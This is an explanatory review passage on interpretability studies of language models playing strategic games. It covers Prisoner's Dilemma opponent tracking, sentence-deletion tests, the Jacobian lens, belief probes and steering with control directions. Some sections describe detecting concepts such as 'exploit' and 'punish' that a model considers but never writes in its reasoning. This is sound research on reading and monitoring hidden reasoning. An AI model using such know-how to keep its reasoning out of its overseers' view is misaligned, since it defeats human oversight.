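Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SOM*, built an agent along these lines. After each round, a language model generates possible explanations of how the opponent's observations led to its action, for instance through a belief about the other players. The program collects these explanations in a graph, with arrows from observations to beliefs to actions. To predict the opponent's next action, the model works through the graph one step at a time, using examples of earlier reasoning that predicted this opponent correctly. The agent then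 uses the prediction to choose its own action.

The researchers tested the system's parts in a variant of the number-picking game where the target was 80% of the average instead of two-thirds. With the full system, GPT-4o's forecasts had an error of 25.3% and it won 61% of the time. Without the graph, the error rose to 43.0% and the win rate fell to 4%.

Better forecasts probably explain some of the improvement, but perhaps not all of it. Adding the intermediate beliefs to the graph lowered the error only from 30.4% to 27.1%, while the win rate rose from 19% to 51%. A small gain in accuracy can decide many rounds of a guessing game, but the extra structure may also have helped in other ways. Replacing the forecast with a wrong one and leaving the rest of the system unchanged would show how much the choice depends on the forecast.

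The "structural causal model" in SOM is a graph of the opponent's decision, so it does not show whether the agent's reasoning about its opponent affects the agent's own move. Even for the opponent's decision, Cao and colleagues caution that the arrows are dependencies inferred from observation "rather than verified causal mechanisms of the opponent's cognition".

The order of the steps also matters. In *EpiAgent* (2026), the prompt that asks for the opponent's next move already contains the agent's chosen action. Such a forecast predicts a reply to that action, so it can influence the action only if the agent can reconsider.

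A forecast may be poor even if it comes before the move and controls it. Sobotka and colleagues found that models acted more strongly on beliefs written into the prompt than on those decoded from their internal states, but did not consistently earn more. Xie and colleagues add that predicting the next action doesn't by itself show that a model is tracking an opponent whose state changes.

If reversing the forecast changes the move, that result is more informative when the second request includes the opponent's past moves, because the model could have ignored the forecast and used those moves instead. Without them, the forecast is the model's only source of information about this particular opponent, so the design almost guarantees that the move will depend on it somewhat.

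## Reading and changing the model's internal state

Editing a rationale can only test a forecast that the model wrote down. A model may also form a forecast without writing it down, and researchers who have the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can look for one.

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them in a series of layers. After the last layer, it uses the activations to score every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine what it writes next. A medium-sized model can have 48 layers with 5,120 activations per token in each, too many to interpret by eye. Researchers therefore use tools to translate activations into words or probabilities. They also change activations to see whether the model's move in the game changes.

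### Five opponents in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube had a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 play 250 games of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, 50 against each of five programs. AllC always cooperates, AllD always defects, and Random picks each action half the time. Tit for Tat cooperates first and then copies the model's last move. Grim cooperates until the model defects once, then defects forever.

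Each game lasted 30 rounds, but the model was told only that there was a 70% chance of another round. The prompt also included the last ten rounds and the payoffs: 3 points each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. Because the prompt included an instruction to think about "what your opponent is likely to do", counting the word "opponent" in these traces would reveal very little.

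Defecting is the best response to AllC, AllD and Random, because nothing the model does affects their later moves. Cooperating is better against Tit for Tat, because steady cooperation earns an average of 10 points over the rest of the game (3/0.3), compared with about 7.3 for steady defection (5 + 0.7/0.3). The same sums apply to Grim until the model first defects, after which defecting is best.

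### Reading belief and action after each sentence

The researchers cut each trace after every sentence, ended the model's reasoning there, and asked two multiple-choice questions: which of the five types is the opponent, and will you cooperate or defect? They recorded the probability the model gave each option. These are the results before the model had written anything and after the full trace.

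| Opponent | Identified correctly, before | After | Probability of best move, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| AllD | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit for Tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

The AllD row shows a forecast that the model has but doesn't use. Before reasoning, the model nearly always recognised an opponent who defects every time, yet it gave defecting in return only a 34% probability. Writing the trace hardly improved the identification, but it raised the probability of defecting, the best move, to 94%.

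Against Random, the model played almost optimally even though it identified its opponent only 26% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Identification wasn't necessary, because defecting against Random earns an average of 3 points a round and cooperating earns 1.5. A player that simply defects most of the time would score well in the first four rows, including Grim's once it has provoked Grim. This habit loses points against Tit for Tat, where reasoning made the model's play worse. The model's choices did depend partly on its opponent, though, since it gave defection a probability of 65% against Tit for Tat and 83% to 94% against the three opponents that never react.

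In 94.6% of the Tit for Tat rounds that the model ended with the wrong type, it had favoured the right one earlier in the trace. Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe rounds in which the model talks itself out of a correct belief. But the reading fluctuates widely, so the right type could rank first for a sentence or two by chance. Some of these errors are also unavoidable, because after ten rounds of mutual defection the visible history is the same for Tit for Tat and AllD.

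The reading for the model's belief about its opponent's type usually settled before the reading for its action. The belief reading stopped changing at a median of 29% of the way through the trace for AllD, 40% for AllC, 67% for Random, 82% for Grim and 88% for Tit for Tat. The action reading settled at 98%. For all five opponents, changes in the belief reading predicted later changes in the action reading better than the reverse.

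This is evidence against the idea that the model picks a move first and then writes a trace to justify it. It is weaker evidence that the belief causes the action, because a third thing, such as rereading the history, could shift the belief first and the action later. The 98% figure may exaggerate the delay, because a reading like this can keep fluctuating slightly long after the model has effectively decided. In one round against AllC, the probability of defecting rose within about five sentences of the belief settling, halfway through the trace, and stayed high until the end.

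### Removing a sentence

The second method deletes one sentence, keeps the rest of the trace as it was, and measures how much the model's word-by-word predictions change in each later sentence. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the tokens of the later sentence. Nearby sentences naturally affect each other more, so the researchers divide by the average for all pairs of sentences in that round that are equally far apart. They count sentence *j* as dependent on sentence *i* if

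KL(*i* → *j*) / average KL at the same distance ≥ 8

Suppose removing sentence 11 changes the predictions in sentence 14 by 0.40, and the average change for sentences three apart is 0.04. The ratio is 10, so the pair counts as linked.

In the same round against AllC, removing a sentence that said the opponent had been "consistently choosing Cooperate" affected the later sentences in which the model settled on its belief about the opponent. The sentences about the opponent formed a dense cluster because the model reread the history several times, and each rereading supported the same conclusion.

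The threshold of eight is relative to the round, so in a trace where no sentence matters much, a tiny effect could still qualify. More importantly, the method measures effects on later words, not on the move. A sentence about the opponent might shape the next paragraph but leave the move unchanged. Asking the model to choose between cooperating and defecting after each deletion would show whether the deleted sentence affected the move.

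### The Jacobian lens

The third method looks for concepts that the model doesn't write down. It uses the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

Suppose a researcher slightly changes one activation in layer 24. The change passes through the remaining layers and slightly alters the final activations, both for this token and for later ones. The Jacobian is a table of all these sensitivities. The lens averages it over many positions and prompts:

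*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer *l*, position *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

Here *h* stands for the list of activations. Multiplying a layer's activations by *J*ₗ converts them into the form the last layer uses. The model's final step then turns them into a ranked list of tokens. This ranking shows what the model is disposed to write, now or later. An older tool, the logit lens, skips the multiplication, so it works near the output but often fails in earlier layers.

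The Jacobian lens treats the rest of the network as a linear formula and uses one average formula for every context. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, found that both approximations caused larger errors in the early layers of the model they tested. They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the effect, and that many of these pairs link a token to itself or to one close by. A word can therefore rank highly just because the model is about to write it. Building the lens from only the most influential 10% to 20% of positions gave better readings.

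The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the lens was most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that it mainly works one token at a time. The lens can return "exploit" but has no single entry for "they expect me to defect", the kind of thought that matters most in many games.

Each model needs its own lens. *REVEAL* (2026), a study of AI agents, used lenses that others had already fitted. The paper links to publicly available code and a publicly available collection of lenses.

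### Words the model never wrote

In one round against Tit for Tat, the lens returned "exploit", "exploitation" and "exploiting" about 3% of the way through the trace, 605 tokens before the model first wrote about being exploited. That is too early for the model to have been just preparing its next word.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues then applied the lens to all 250 games. They kept the top 20 tokens at each position and sorted the most frequent ones into seven families. For each family, they calculated the share of rounds in which the lens returned a word from that family but the trace contained none.

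| Family | Some of the listed words | In the lens but never in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Self as victim | selfish, vulnerable, sucker, naive | 96.9% |
| Exploitation | exploit, exploited | 73.9% |
| Punishment | punish, retaliate, vengeance | 70.6% |
| Giving up | forever, permanent | 68.3% |
| Hedging | unlikely, confused, stuck | 47.4% |
| Risk | betray, gamble, risky | 46.8% |
| Reciprocity | mirror, mutual, forgive | 2.4% |

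A search of the traces for "punish" and "retaliate" would find nothing in those 70.6% of rounds, but the lens suggests that the model still considered punishment. A model can consider something without writing it down, so a low mention rate is poor evidence that it ignores its opponent.

But the lens readings are also matched to word lists, so they share some of the labelling problems of a keyword count. "Forever" is on the list for giving up, but it could describe Grim, who defects forever. "Punishment" could mean punishing the opponent or being punished by it. The lists also miss some relevant readings. In the Tit for Tat round, the lens returned the Chinese word for "retaliate" and the fragment "Pun", and neither is on the printed list. Errors in labelling the text matter too, since a trace containing "they might get back at me" would count as never mentioning punishment.

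The lens also has many chances to return a listed word. If a stretch of text contains 50 tokens, the top 20 at each position give 1,000 candidates for every layer. When the researchers divided each trace into 40 equal parts, words about punishment appeared in 56% of the parts against AllD and 59% against AllC, although neither ever punishes anyone. The rates were 68% for Grim, 70% for Tit for Tat and 74% for Random, which doesn't react to the model's moves. The differences between opponents are statistically reliable, but some of these words may appear because the model associates "Cooperate" and "Defect" with the many texts about the Prisoner's Dilemma that discuss punishment. Running the lens on traces from a game with the same payoffs but neutral names for the actions would help measure this effect.

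*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) judges whether a model privately doubts a statement by counting words related to falsity in the lens readings, so its result also depends on which words it counts.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not alter any of the internal concepts. They suggest removing a family's activations at the point where the belief settles to test whether the model can then abandon a wrong conclusion. Until someone runs this test, the unspoken words show only what was present while the model reasoned, not what led it to defect.

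### Decoding a belief and changing it

Sobotka and colleagues did intervene, using three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They first trained probes, which are simple formulas that predict a known fact from the activations:

prediction = *W* × activations + *b*

The researchers fit *W* and *b* on games where they knew the answer, then tested the probe on new games. They used the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model named its move. In two-action games, the probes decoded how often the opponent plays each action and the equilibrium strategies. In a larger version of Kuhn poker, they decoded an opponent's hidden card. In The Chameleon, where one player doesn't know the secret word and tries to blend in, they decoded that player's identity and the word.

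The decoded beliefs were more accurate than the models' stated ones in four of the five tasks. The exception was the secret-word task, where the researchers had to use a cruder method than a trained probe.

A probe can decode a quantity accurately even if the model hasn't inferred it. Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of formula on the raw history and payoffs instead of the activations. It predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, because the strategy is close to a simple tally of past moves. It predicted the equilibrium and the opponent's type no better than chance, so the probes for those two are better evidence that the model had done some inference.

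The next step was to change the beliefs by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs:

new activations = old activations + *α* × direction

The researchers took the steering direction from the probe's weights, for example the ones that raise the predicted chance of the opponent playing A. The strength *α* was between 1 and 20. The target was the model's move probabilities in a version of the game where the belief was true. A trial counted as a success if steering brought the model's move probabilities closer to that target.

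In a hypothetical trial, the model plays A 30% of the time before steering, and would play it 80% of the time against an opponent who really fits the new belief. If steering raises the figure to 45%, the gap to that 80% target falls from 50 points to 35, and the trial counts as a success. A rise to only 31% would also count, so the success rate measures the direction of the change and not its size.

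Steering succeeded in around 70% of trials in the two-action games, where chance is 50%. For gpt-oss in poker, it succeeded in about half, no better than chance. Sobotka and colleagues conclude that a causal path from belief to action exists but is weak.

In that study, best responses to the decoded beliefs would have beaten the models' own play in about 95% of games. This figure exaggerates the problem because it compares the best response with the model's move probabilities, so a model that gave 99% to the best action would still fall slightly short and count among the 95%. The average size of the loss is more informative. Newer models seem to do better. GPT-5.4 mini would have gained from following its stated beliefs in only 8.5% of two-action games, though in 28.1% of three-action games.

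### Why a decodable belief may not be a used one

A model could store its forecast twice, in activations *x* and *y*, while its later layers use only *x* to choose the move. If the two values were always equal, a probe that read only *y* would be perfectly accurate, even though adding to *x* would change the move and adding to *y* would not. The probe's accuracy therefore can't show whether it has found the value that the model uses.

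Real probes can fail in this way. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compared probes fitted by ordinary least squares with "ridge" probes, which penalise large weights. The ordinary probe for Llama 2 decoded its training data best, but steering with it left an error of 13.7, the same as without steering. Steering with the best ridge probe reduced the error to 7.1. Testing on new data revealed the ordinary probe's weakness in Llama 2, but not in a second, artificial task, where it still decoded much better than the ridge probe even though steering with it had no effect.

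*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar split within single probes. Removing features that both the probe and the model used changed the model's output much more often than removing random features or features that only the probe used.

Sobotka and colleagues' weak steering results therefore have at least two explanations. The models may hold a belief and fail to act on it, or the probe's direction may capture only part of what the models act on. Sobotka and colleagues treat the second explanation as one way the first could happen, because accurate information is available when the models choose and they don't fully use it. That is a reasonable definition of a gap between belief and action, but it means the steering results can't show how much the models' actual expectations affect their moves.

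A model can also play well without a belief that a probe can find. In a test where the opponent's possible types differed only in their payoffs, the probes were least accurate, yet Llama chose the best response to the true type 94% of the time. It may have reacted directly to the history and payoffs, as Switcher would, without working out the type.

### Which control directions a steering test needs

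A strong enough push in any direction can change a move. Suppose a model's bias towards the letter A makes it pick A 95% of the time. Noise that makes the model less certain will lower that probability, moving it towards any lower target. A meaningless direction could therefore succeed in more than half of trials, so 50% isn't a safe baseline. This matters for the two-action games because the models often gave A a probability above 90% when it was the best response, but were much less reliable when the best response was B.

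*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested three control directions that rule out different explanations. The first three rows below describe them, and the other rows describe further checks suited to games.

| Control | What it would mean if it worked as well as the belief direction |
|---|---|
| A random direction of the same length | Any push of that size changes the move |
| A direction learned from the same examples with shuffled labels | The effect comes from the examples, not from the belief |
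| A direction that disrupts unrelated prompts equally | The effect is general disruption |
| A direction for an irrelevant fact about the game, such as the round number | Any change to the game's representation has this effect |
| The belief direction with the names of the moves swapped | If the same letter still gains, the direction favours a letter |

In that study, the learned direction moved behaviour by an average of 0.124 on its scale, while all three controls stayed near zero. Random directions can have larger effects, though. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The learned directions had much larger effects, but comparing them only with the unsteered model would have misjudged their size. Using several random directions is better, since a single one may be unusual.

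Swapping the names of the moves matters because games often call them A and B, so a direction that seems to represent "the opponent will play A" might partly just make the model write "A". *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering with five random directions under different ways of writing the answers. The average effect was large with the original labels and zero when the labels were reversed.

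The strength and layer of steering also have to be chosen carefully. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), steering a model towards altruism changed its language and made it give away more money. At high strengths, however, its stated reasoning no longer matched its choices, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Strong steering away from altruism even increased some offers. A researcher who keeps raising the strength until the model's move changes may therefore be studying a model that no longer works properly.

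*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that steering a belief typically works in only one or a few layers. Sobotka and colleagues picked the layer where their probe decoded best. For the opponent's strategy in Llama and Qwen, that was layer 10, the earliest they tried. Steering a later layer might have had a stronger effect on the move, so a weak result at one layer is not enough to conclude that the model doesn't use the belief.

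The Jacobian lens also supplies a direction for each token, so it could help test whether unspoken words affect the model's choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A researcher could subtract the direction for "punish" while the model is forming its belief about the opponent, then ask it to cooperate or defect. If this lowered the probability of defecting from 85% to 60%, and subtracting control directions lowered it only to 82%, the unspoken concept would account for about 22 points of the drop.

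### Closed models

Outside researchers can't run these tests on the leading commercial models, because the companies don't release the weights or provide activations through their interfaces. Sobotka and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only through their answers. The companies can examine their own models, as the lens readings from Claude Sonnet 4.5 show. But most published results on games come from smaller open models, which may handle beliefs differently.

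One alternative is to have the model keep a written record of its beliefs. In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play Texas Hold'em and maintain a profile of each opponent, with numerical scores for traits such as aggressiveness and a short written summary. The models received these profiles before each decision. The researchers then changed one score without changing the summary and replayed the decision 50 times for each model and direction of change.

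Changing the aggressiveness score altered 26% of decisions, and 89% of those changes were in the expected direction. The results for risk tolerance were almost the same. Random variation between replays would also alter some decisions, but not so consistently in the expected direction. The true effect may be larger, because the unchanged summary could contradict the new score.

Wang and colleagues call these profiles part of the agent's internal state, but the profiles are text in the prompt. The test shows that the models use a profile when the prompt includes one, but not that they would form one without being asked.
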